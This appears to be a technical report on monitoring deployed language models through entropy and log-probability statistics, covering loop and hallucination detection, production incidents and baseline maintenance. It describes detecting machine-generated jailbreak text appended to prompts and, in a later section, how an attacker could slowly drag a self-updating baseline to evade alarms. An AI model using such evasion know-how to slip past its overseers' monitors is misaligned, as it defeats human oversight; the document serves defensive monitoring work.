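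Ettifouri and colleagues point out that entropy can be low both when a model is making progress and when it is stuck in a loop. Their monitor of a compressed reasoning model therefore also counts repeated text.

### Why surprise minus entropy averages zero

The difference between each token's surprise and the entropy at that step averages zero whenever the software samples tokens from the model's own distribution, whether or not the text is true. An alarm that looks for a persistently positive difference would therefore not reliably detect false text generated this way.

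The proof takes three steps. Suppose that, given the text so far, the model assigns probability p to each possible next token.

1. If the software draws a particular token, its surprise is −log p.
2. The software draws that token with probability p, so the expected surprise is the sum of p × (−log p) over all tokens.
3. That sum is the definition of the entropy H, so the expected value of surprise minus entropy is H − H, or zero.

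If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. Surprise minus entropy is about −0.45 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 1.50 for the third. Weighted by probability, these differences are −0.31, 0.16 and 0.15, which add up to zero. The calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it applies equally to a correct proof and an invented citation. When a model is stuck in a confident loop, surprise and entropy are both close to zero at every step, so their difference is too.

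The result holds only if the software calculates entropy from the same distribution it samples from. Suppose it records entropy at a temperature of 1 but samples at 0.5. It then draws the likeliest token about 91 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, and the expected surprise falls to 0.49, so the difference averages about −0.32 per token. The statistic could therefore be used to detect a change in the temperature setting, but not to judge the quality of the text.

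*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor built on this difference. The monitor kept a running total and raised an alarm when the total left a band calculated from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far a sum of limited, zero-average steps is likely to stray. In tests on artificial token streams, 100 of each kind, it raised alarms on 63 percent of healthy streams and 42 percent of confident loops. A total with a zero average still wanders, and it wanders further when entropy is high, so healthy text, which has moderate entropy, left the band more often than the loops did.

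They replaced the difference with a score that gave 70 percent of its weight to repeated text and 30 percent to sudden rises in entropy, and fed this score into a CUSUM. The new monitor raised no alarms on healthy streams and detected every confident loop. But they had built the streams to demonstrate the mechanism, so these perfect results are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on real text.

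Detection was harder on real text, in a test that used 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection and a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a poorly chosen baseline, the new monitor raised alarms on more than 90 percent of responses. After it was recalibrated on healthy responses, about 60 percent of the responses it flagged were failures, compared with 38 percent of all responses. Loops were rare. A more common failure was not finishing within the 2,048-token limit, which accounted for up to 49 percent of the compressed model's wrong answers.

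### Finding adversarial text in prompts

An alarm can miss a fault that changes the model's uncertainty if uncertainty varies just as much across ordinary requests. In some adversarial prompts, for example, a harmful request is followed by software-generated text meant to make the model comply. Recent versions of this text read fluently, so the whole prompt looks no more unusual than a normal one.

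In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried to use the model's entropy as it read a prompt to detect appended adversarial text. Their baseline was the median entropy over the system prompt, and they measured spread by the median distance from it. They used both to standardize the entropy at each token of the user's message, then added the results in a cumulative sum (CUSUM) that tracked only rises.

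They compared this with perplexity, which is e raised to the mean surprise. Windowed perplexity divides the message into windows of up to 20 tokens and uses the highest perplexity of any window. For each of six open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the test set contained 1,012 adversarial prompts and 1,012 harmless ones. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks, so perplexity over the whole message distinguished attacks from harmless prompts only about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51.

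The CUSUM reached F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity on each model. The advantage was largest on LLaMA-2-7B (0.82 against 0.74). On Vicuna-7B, the two methods had the same F1, and windowed perplexity had the higher AUROC.

On LLaMA-2-7B they also tested which mattered more, the score or the method of accumulating it. The table gives F1 scores:

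| Method | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CUSUM | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Accumulating evidence improved the results by 12 to 14 points, while replacing entropy with surprise improved them by 3 to 6. Surprise works here because the model didn't generate the prompt, so the zero-average result doesn't apply.

The CUSUM also located the attack well. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80 percent of the prompts it flagged were adversarial, and in all of these the alarm came inside the appended text. With windowed perplexity, alarms were confined to the appended text in only 17 to 46 percent of the flagged prompts, depending on the window.

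These figures imply that the CUSUM caught about 84 percent of the adversarial prompts and flagged about 22 percent of the harmless ones. If 4 percent of real prompts were adversarial, only about one alarm in seven would be correct. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore also tried the CUSUM as a filter in front of LLaMA Guard, a separate safety classifier that takes about half a second per prompt. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2 percent of them adversarial, the filter reduced calls to the classifier by 17 to 22 percent at the threshold with the best F1. A different threshold reduced calls by 34 to 42 percent with almost the same F1.

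The method covers only machine-generated text at the end of a request. A harmful request written in ordinary persuasive language may not cause a sustained rise in entropy. The results concern the text a model reads, so they don't show that the entropy of its own output would reveal an attack.

### Detecting a loop and warning of it

An alarm during a response can be meant to classify the finished response, detect a failure already under way, or warn before the failure begins. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called PREWARN that measures all three. The test needs a threshold fixed in advance and a label for the onset, which is the first token of the failure.

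They applied it to repetition loops in three open models, Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model generated ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, code, instruction following and medicine. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the responses that reached the length limit for loops and marked where any loop began. Human reviewers checked its labels in the test data. The main test set had 365 prompts and contained 116 looping responses from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral.

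For each monitor, they chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5 percent of healthy responses in a separate validation set raised an alarm at any point. They then ran the monitor on the test responses and compared its first alarm with the onset.

Some monitors used only the response length, the amount of repeated text, or unusually low average entropy or surprise over recent tokens. Other monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations at one layer. The researchers trained the probes on labelled loops to raise an alarm starting 256 tokens before a loop began. A frozen probe reads the model's activations unchanged, while an adapted probe also has a small number of added, trained weights in the layers below it and needs a second pass through those layers.

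As a reference for chance, random alarms flagged each token with a small fixed probability. In the table, "early" is the share of looping responses with an alarm in which the first alarm came before the onset:

| Monitor | AUROC, Apertus | Loops with an alarm, Apertus | Median first alarm, Apertus | Early, Apertus | Early, Llama | Early, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 985 tokens after onset | 25% | 34% | 17% |
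| Response length | 0.999 | 100% | 3,276 after | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated tokens | 0.998 | 100% | 230 after | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Windowed surprise | 0.996 | 100% | 400 after | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Windowed entropy | 0.997 | 100% | 536 after | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Frozen probe | 0.999 | 100% | 172 before | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 0.998 | 100% | 232 before | 72% | 58% | 39% |

Windowed entropy distinguished looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly on Apertus, but its first alarm came before the loop in only 11 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for random alarms. This comparison makes entropy look slightly worse than it was, because the 25 percent covers only looping responses in which a random alarm occurred, and those were 32 percent of the total. Entropy gave an early alarm for 11 percent of all loops on Apertus, 10 percent on Llama and 7 percent on Mistral,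 compared with 8, 10 and 6 percent for random alarms. Entropy was therefore about as good as chance at warning of a loop.

The few early alarms from windowed entropy also seem unrelated to the approaching loop. On Apertus, it flagged 2.3 percent of the 256 tokens before the loop began and 5.4 percent of earlier tokens. If entropy had started to fall as the loop approached, the first figure would have been higher.

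A loop's onset is the first token of its first cycle, when nothing has yet repeated. The model's confidence rises only when it starts to copy that cycle, so entropy contains no evidence of the loop until after the onset. Defining the onset later would make every monitor appear to detect loops sooner.

Normal variation adds to the delay, because healthy responses also contain short stretches of very confident text. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent, alarms that averaged entropy over 64 tokens or fewer flagged less than 2 percent of the looping text in every model. Alarms that averaged it over 512 tokens flagged 67 percent of the looping text on Apertus and 62 percent on Mistral, but only 2 percent on Llama.

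A late alarm can still save computing time. On Apertus, half of the loops ran for more than 3,276 tokens before reaching the limit, while the median entropy alarm came after 536 tokens. Stopping generation at the alarm would therefore avoid most of the wasted text.

The AUROC column doesn't show any of these differences. Looping responses all ran to the length limit, so a rule that flagged only the last token of a response at the limit achieved 0.999 on Apertus without giving any early warning. Even random scores reached 0.890, because longer responses have more chances to contain a high one. When De Negri and colleagues kept only a probe's highest score in each response, the AUROC stayed the same, but almost all the early alarms disappeared.

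Probes are better at giving early warnings, but they need labelled failures and access to activations, so API customers can't build them. On programming and medical prompts from sources not used in training, the share of early alarms from the frozen probes fell to 20 percent on Llama and 12 percent on Mistral. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may have been partly measuring length.

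### How quickly a monitor can detect a hallucination

In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured the delay between the first token of a hallucination and the alarm. The test data were 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked unsupported statements. Of these responses, 943 contained at least one unsupported statement. The detectors used 33 features per token, including log-probabilities, text statistics and estimates of whether one statement follows from another.

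A theorem by Gary Lorden sets a minimum for the average delay when false alarms are rare:

Delay ≥ log(average run length)/D

Here D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token provides, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats. With an average run length of 100 tokens between false alarms, the minimum is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another way of estimating D gave a minimum of 1.6 tokens. Both minimums are probably too low, because the calculations assume that neighbouring tokens are independent.

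The actual detectors were much slower at the same false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM assuming normal distributions | About 41 tokens | Not given |
| Linear classifier | 30.8 | 31% |
| Decision trees | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The recurrent network reads the features in order and learns how much evidence each token provides, so Itkin describes it as a learned CUSUM. The CUSUM that assumed normal distributions was the slowest because real features aren't normally distributed.

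With a delay of 11 to 13 tokens, the false statement is often complete before the alarm, because hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens. This delay excludes missed onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

The allowed false-alarm rate was also high. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 70 percent of clean responses would contain at least one if errors were independent. Reducing that share to 5 percent, as in PREWARN, would require a rate of about one false alarm per 2,340 tokens. The theoretical minimum would then rise only to 2.2 tokens, but real detectors would probably miss even more onsets.

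About two-thirds of the improvement from the linear classifier to the recurrent CUSUM came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence. The result for adversarial prompts was the opposite, perhaps because the appended text is longer than a typical hallucination and gives a CUSUM more time to build up.

Itkin tested repeated sampling by generating five extra responses per request and measuring how far they contradicted each sentence. The new feature contained additional information, but it made the detector neither faster nor more accurate. Supported and unsupported text differed mostly in the spread of the features, while an ordinary CUSUM responds only to a change in their average.

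### Which faults each score can register

The next table combines these results with conclusions that follow from the definitions of the scores. "Untested" marks cases that the experiments above don't cover.

| Fault | Entropy | Surprise minus entropy | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant errors | Rises | No change on average | Samples disagree more |
| Confident errors | Little or no change | No change on average | Samples agree on the wrong answer |
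| Repetition loops | Falls after the first cycle | No change on average | Untested |
| Unnecessary refusals | Usually falls | No change on average | Samples agree on refusing |
| Machine-generated attack text in a prompt | Rises as the model reads it | Untested | Untested |
| Sampling temperature differs from the recorded one | Changes only through the text | Moves away from zero | Samples agree more or less than before |

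Entropy responds to the most faults, but some raise it and others lower it. An update that causes both hesitant errors, which raise entropy, and loops, which lower it, can therefore leave the mean unchanged. Counting unusually high and unusually low scores separately would still reveal the loops.

None of the three scores is enough to detect confident errors. The operator has to compare answers with a trusted source, run the code the model writes, or ask people to review a sample.

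### From one response to a window of many

A score that is too weak to judge one answer can still reveal a fall in accuracy across many. Suppose the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 50 to 40 percent while mean entropy stayed at 0.177 nats for right answers and 0.371 for wrong ones. The overall mean would rise by a tenth of the difference, or 0.019 nats. Assuming again that the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, that is about 0.085 standard deviations, and the expected shift would reach three standard errors in a window of about 1,250 responses.

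In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested this kind of averaging. They reduced the entropies in each response to a short list of numbers, trained a small classifier to predict whether the answer was correct, and averaged its predictions over each subject area. Across nine models and ten science and mathematics benchmarks, the averages often followed the real accuracy. On real conversations, where another language model rated the answers, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings reached 0.91 for the best models. But the method didn't work on every model, so an operator needs to check it against labelled answers before relying on it.

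Averaging reduces random variation but can't create a signal that the individual scores lack. If an update makes a model confidently give outdated prices, the mean entropy of a million responses may be the same as before, and a larger window would only measure that mean more precisely.

The results on timing carry over least well to rolling windows. PREWARN and Itkin measure delay in tokens within one response, but with a rolling window, delay is counted in responses. A window of completed responses includes the whole of each loop, so it captures the fall in entropy even though that fall came 500 tokens too late to prevent the loop. The alarm can't come before the first faulty response, but it is still early if it comes after 20 of them instead of 2,000.

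A rule that flags responses reaching the length limit is useless as an early warning but can work well over a window. In the PREWARN data for Apertus, 3.2 percent of responses looped. The entropy alarm and the length rule both flagged all of these, but the entropy alarm also flagged 6.2 percent of healthy responses, compared with only 0.2 percent for the length rule. If the share of loops doubled, the expected number of entropy alarms in a window of 400 responses would rise from 37 to 49, or about two standard deviations. The expected number of responses reaching the length limit would rise from 14 to 26, or 3.5 standard deviations. Any customer can count these responses without access to the model's probabilities.

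## Finding the cause of an alarm and maintaining the monitor

An alarm shows that recent uncertainty scores differ from the baseline, but not why they differ or whether anyone received worse answers. If extraction scores rise from 0.10 to 0.12 nats, customers may be sending longer documents, a new model version may be generating fake invoice numbers, or the logging software may have a bug. Chauvin and colleagues accept this limitation for log-probability tracking, which can't distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change. They recommend it as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation.

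### Candidate causes and the checks that separate them

| Candidate cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| New users or requests | Break the change down by task type and customer | The mix part is large, or only new customers' scores have moved |
| Edited prompt template | Replay saved requests in the old and new templates | Scores change with the template |
| Changed retrieval documents | Replay saved requests with the stored documents and with freshly retrieved ones | Scores change with the documents |
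| New model version | Replay saved requests on both versions, on the same server | Scores change with the version |
| Sampling settings | Have the current model score old responses | Old text gets its old log-probabilities, but new responses to the same requests score differently |
| Serving hardware or software | Send saved requests to every server | Scores differ between servers running the same version |
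| Attack | Read a random sample of responses and list the accounts behind the change | A few accounts sent similar, unusual requests, or the system changed without an approved release |
| Logging error | Recalculate scores from the raw probabilities | The recalculated scores match the baseline |

A logging error is worth ruling out first because the check takes minutes. Suppose an engineer rewrites the scoring code and uses base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. This multiplies every score by 1.44, so the score for extraction rises from 0.10 to 0.144 and the score for stories from 1.00 to 1.44, even though the responses haven't changed. A rise of the same proportion in every task type is a strong sign of this kind of mistake.

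Replaying saved requests works like a fixed test prompt. If requests from the reference period still get their old scores, the model and servers probably haven't changed, and the cause is a change in their input. This test requires that the operator stored each request exactly as the model received it, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. Otherwise, the replay will use the current template and documents, and the operator can't separate their effects from the model's.

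A replay, like a fixed test prompt, needs fewer responses than a comparison of live traffic. With the same standard deviations as in the fixed-prompt example, a rise of 0.02 in extraction scores is seven standard errors in a replay of 100 requests, but less than three between two separate sets of 100 live requests.

Two changes often happen together. Suppose a team edits the template and updates the document collection in the same week, and the extraction score rises to 0.13. The operator can replay the same requests with all four combinations of old and new templates and documents. If the score is 0.13 with the new documents and 0.10 with the old ones, with either template, the document update caused the increase.

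Comparing servers doesn't work if a software update reached all of them at once. The operator can instead restore the old software on one server and send the same requests to it and to an updated one.

None of these checks shows whether the change is harmful, so somebody has to read a sample of the responses. The sample should be random, because the highest-scoring responses would look odd in any week. Mixing in unlabeled responses from the reference period helps keep the reader from finding faults just because the alarm led them to expect some. If the reader finds no faults in 60 responses, up to 5 percent of responses could still be faulty.

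Customers can replay their own requests, but they can't compare servers or restore an old version. The provider may also tell them little about the problem. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice posted on October 27, listed three affected API components and announced an investigation of "a potential issue", but it initially gave neither the cause nor the share of requests affected.

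### An investigation with several causes

Sometimes an investigation finds no single cause. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a team's investigation. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slight problems with some older machines and removed them. They also tested successive versions of the client software and two months of prompt changes, and found that neither had caused a decline.

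The team then compared the raw tokens that reached the model over several months. Two extra newline characters had appeared around the description of the available tools, but further analysis suggested that they didn't affect performance. A sensitive monitor of log-probabilities might well have raised an alarm over them.

One bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may produce made the model switch languages mid-sentence, and it affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users had also changed their behaviour. More sessions were using compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. Tibo concluded that several small problems and shifts in behaviour had combined, and that there was no large fault.

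### Why identical requests get different log-probabilities

A replay can produce slightly different scores even when nothing has changed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of this variation to how servers group requests.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

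A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, the software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the logits. The same batch always gives the same result, but a user can't control which other requests are in it.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two tokens are almost tied. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which 1,000 answers to one prompt at a temperature of zero included 80 different texts. Chugh adds in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another. Because a tiny difference can lead to a different text, scores for whole responses are noisier than first-token log-probabilities.

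The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which can slow the server down. With software that did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports adding this method to SGLang, an open-source serving program. An operator who uses it can replay requests exactly, so any difference in the answers means that something has changed. Results may still differ between hardware types or software versions.

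Everyone else should measure the noise across busy and quiet hours before interpreting a small shift, because requests sent within the same minute share similar server conditions. Suppose the log-probability of one token has a standard deviation of 0.01 within an hour, and the hourly averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. For ten requests sent in one hour, the standard error is √(0.02² + 0.01²/10), or 0.020. A shift of 0.03 is then only 1.5 standard errors, but it would look like 9.5 if the variation between hours were ignored. Averaging ten requests an hour over a whole day reduces the standard error to 0.004 if the hours are independent, which makes the same shift about 7 standard errors.

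### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September of that year:

- **Misrouting.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs. The share was 0.8 percent at first. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased it, and it peaked at 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. About 30 percent of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.
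- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a misconfiguration sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.
- **Dropped tokens.** A change to the sampling code in late August exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

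Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from ordinary variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. The first fault had been live for about three weeks when the investigation began, and it was fixed after 30 days. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on September 17.

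Existing checks missed the bugs for several reasons. Anthropic's evaluations were noisy and didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on August 29 with the load-balancing change.

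### Whether an uncertainty monitor could have detected them

Anthropic published no entropy measurements from the incident, so any answer is an inference from how the bugs worked.

Misrouting would have been hard to see in overall averages. It may not have changed uncertainty, but suppose it raised each affected score by 0.5 standard deviations. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the average would rise by 0.004 standard deviations, and a window would need more than 560,000 responses for the expected shift to reach three standard errors. A busy service has that many, but small errors in the baseline would be larger than the shift. With 16 percent misrouted, about 1,400 responses would be enough. If the monitor grouped short requests by server pool, the full 0.5 shift would appear in one pool, and 36 responses would be enough.

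A monitor that used the faulty server's own probabilities might have missed the corrupted output, because the server had assigned the wrong token a high probability. Scoring a sample of responses on different hardware would have worked better. If a healthy server gave a stray Thai word a probability of one in a million, the word's surprisal would be 13.8 nats. Anthropic has since added a simpler test for unexpected characters.

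The dropped tokens are the best case for uncertainty monitoring. Surprise minus entropy normally averages about zero, but not when the software discards the most likely token. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, dropping the first token raises the expected surprise from 0.80 to 1.84 nats, a difference of 1.04. If this happened at 1 percent of tokens, the average would rise by about 0.01 per token. That rise would reach three standard errors after about 41,000 tokens, or roughly 200 responses of 200 tokens. The calculation assumes every token has these three probabilities and the monitor records them before the faulty step. Mean entropy might have changed very little.

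### A similar incident in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more faults, all in the software around the model. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a caching bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, a new system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic removed the limits four days later, after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3 percent drop.

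Weeks of testing missed the effect of the prompt, and finding the cause of the caching bug took more than a week. InfoQ (2026) gives several reasons, including that staff used different builds from the public and that the original evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop.

A fixed test prompt sent to the API wouldn't have detected the faults, because they didn't affect the API. A monitor inside Claude Code might have detected the change in reasoning effort and the word limits within hours. However, engineers expected both changes to alter the output, so they could easily have dismissed the alarm. Comparing sessions that had been idle with sessions that hadn't would have shown the caching bug most clearly. These are inferences too, since Anthropic published no uncertainty scores for this incident either.

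Stella Laurenzo, a customer, found evidence of a change in Claude Code without using any probabilities. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. The symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's later explanation, although that explanation doesn't verify every claim she made. Counts of actions can therefore be a useful addition to uncertainty scores.

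### DriftGuard: entropy beside four other measures

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of measures on a small classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. The classifier's entropy is calculated over two labels rather than over possible next tokens, but it plays the same role. The monitor compares a recent batch with a reference batch on five kinds of measure and raises an alarm if any of them passes its limit.

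In the first test, they trained the classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments collection and applied it to 6,500 from 2017. In the second, they trained it on a different collection and applied it to DynaHate, which contains hate speech written to fool classifiers. The table shows one measure of each kind:

| Measure | Limit | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between text distributions | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
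| Change in share of attacks on identity groups | 0.005 | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Change in mean entropy, in bits | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Change in mean predicted toxicity | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
| Change in share of comments that are toxic but missed | 0.005 | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

On DynaHate, entropy gave a clear alarm although the text distance stayed below its limit. On Civil Comments, the classifier missed more toxic comments while its entropy hardly changed, as happens when a classifier makes confident errors.

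The two measures that raised alarms on Civil Comments both depend on human labels. Without labels, an operator could have used only text distance, entropy and predicted toxicity, none of which raised an alarm. The combination therefore still needs labelled samples. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes in live use, but didn't test either.

Combining measures also increases false alarms, because any of the full rule's seven conditions can trigger one. Xin and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on unshifted batches, and at least one limit, a rise of 0.005 in the share of missed comments, looks low. Even with a perfect reference, chance alone would cause a larger rise in about 5 percent of batches of 6,500.

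### Resetting a baseline after a release

An approved release, including an edit to the system prompt, can change the model's normal level of uncertainty, so the old baseline may no longer apply. The engineer responsible for the release shouldn't be able to reset the baseline alone, because a reset also stops any valid alarm about the release. A second person should approve the reset and record the date, the reason and the versions of the model, prompt and serving software.

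Before approving a reset, the operator should replay saved requests on the old and new versions and use the results to predict the new baseline. Suppose the operator predicts that average uncertainty on extraction requests will fall from 0.10 to 0.08, but the first 400 live requests average 0.09. The gap of 0.01 is four standard errors, so something besides the release has probably changed. A reset based only on live traffic would have included that unexplained change in the new baseline.

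A gradual rollout makes this comparison easier because both versions serve similar requests at the same time. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable. The operator should also keep the old baseline, since a release may have to be reversed.

### Manipulating a baseline that updates itself

An attacker can gradually shift a baseline that updates automatically, because nobody has to approve each change. Suppose the baseline for extraction moves 5 percent of the way towards each day's mean, and the standard error of that mean is 0.0035. An attacker sends enough unusual requests to keep the daily mean two standard errors (0.007) above the baseline, below the alarm limit of three. The baseline then rises by 0.05 × 0.007, or 0.00035, each day. After 200 days it has risen from 0.10 to 0.17, so a daily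 mean of 0.17, which would have triggered an alarm at the start, no longer does.

Capping the baseline's total movement helps against this attack, but leaving out days with alarms doesn't, because the attack causes none. If the baseline can't move more than 0.01 from its last approved value without a review, the attack reaches the cap after 29 days. Limiting each account's share of the updates also helps, because the attacker then has to control more accounts.

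### Recording alarms and protecting attention

An alarm record should contain the statistic, its limit, the task type, the versions in use, the checks people ran and any cause they found. It should also classify the alarm as a harmful change, a harmless change, a false alarm or unexplained. Counting unexplained alarms as false would make the monitor look worse than it is and encourage the operator to raise the limit.

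Repeated false alarms tire engineers, so they find fewer faults even when the software stays the same. If the monitor detects 90 percent of faults but engineers properly investigate only 60 percent of alarms, they will find 54 percent of faults. The operator can use the record to identify false alarms that share a cause, such as a nightly change in traffic, and correct the baseline. If an engineer has to mute an alarm in the meantime, the mute should expire automatically.

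### Auditing quiet periods

Alarm records do not include faults that the monitor missed. To estimate how many it missed, the operator can choose days without alarms at random, replay saved requests and have people read samples of those days' responses.

Suppose a monitor raised alarms on 15 days in one year, 6 of which had real faults, and the operator audits 50 of the 350 quiet days. If one audited day had a fault, the estimate for all 350 is 7 faulty days. The monitor would then have detected 6 of 13 faulty days, or 46 percent. This figure is very uncertain, because one fault in 50 days is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, or 37 faulty quiet days. The monitor could therefore have detected as few as 14 percent of the faulty days.

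An audit can miss faults too. A sample of 30 responses has a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one faulty response if the fault affects 16 percent of requests, as misrouting did at its peak at Anthropic. At the initial rate of 0.8 percent, the chance is only 21 percent. User complaints can help reveal faults that an audit misses if the operator links each complaint to the server and version involved, as OpenAI did during the Codex investigation.

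### When a provider withdraws log-probabilities

The monitor should raise a separate alarm when log-probabilities are missing. The customer can first check whether another route to the same model still works. When OpenAI stopped accepting one-token requests for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

If no route works, the customer needs a different score, such as disagreement between repeated samples. The old baseline can't be converted to the new score, so it is best to collect both scores for several weeks while log-probabilities are still available. With 200 extractions a day, scoring 1 percent of them this way would give only 56 reference scores in four weeks. Scoring 10 percent would give 560, but at ten extra answers each, it would double the volume of generated text during that period.
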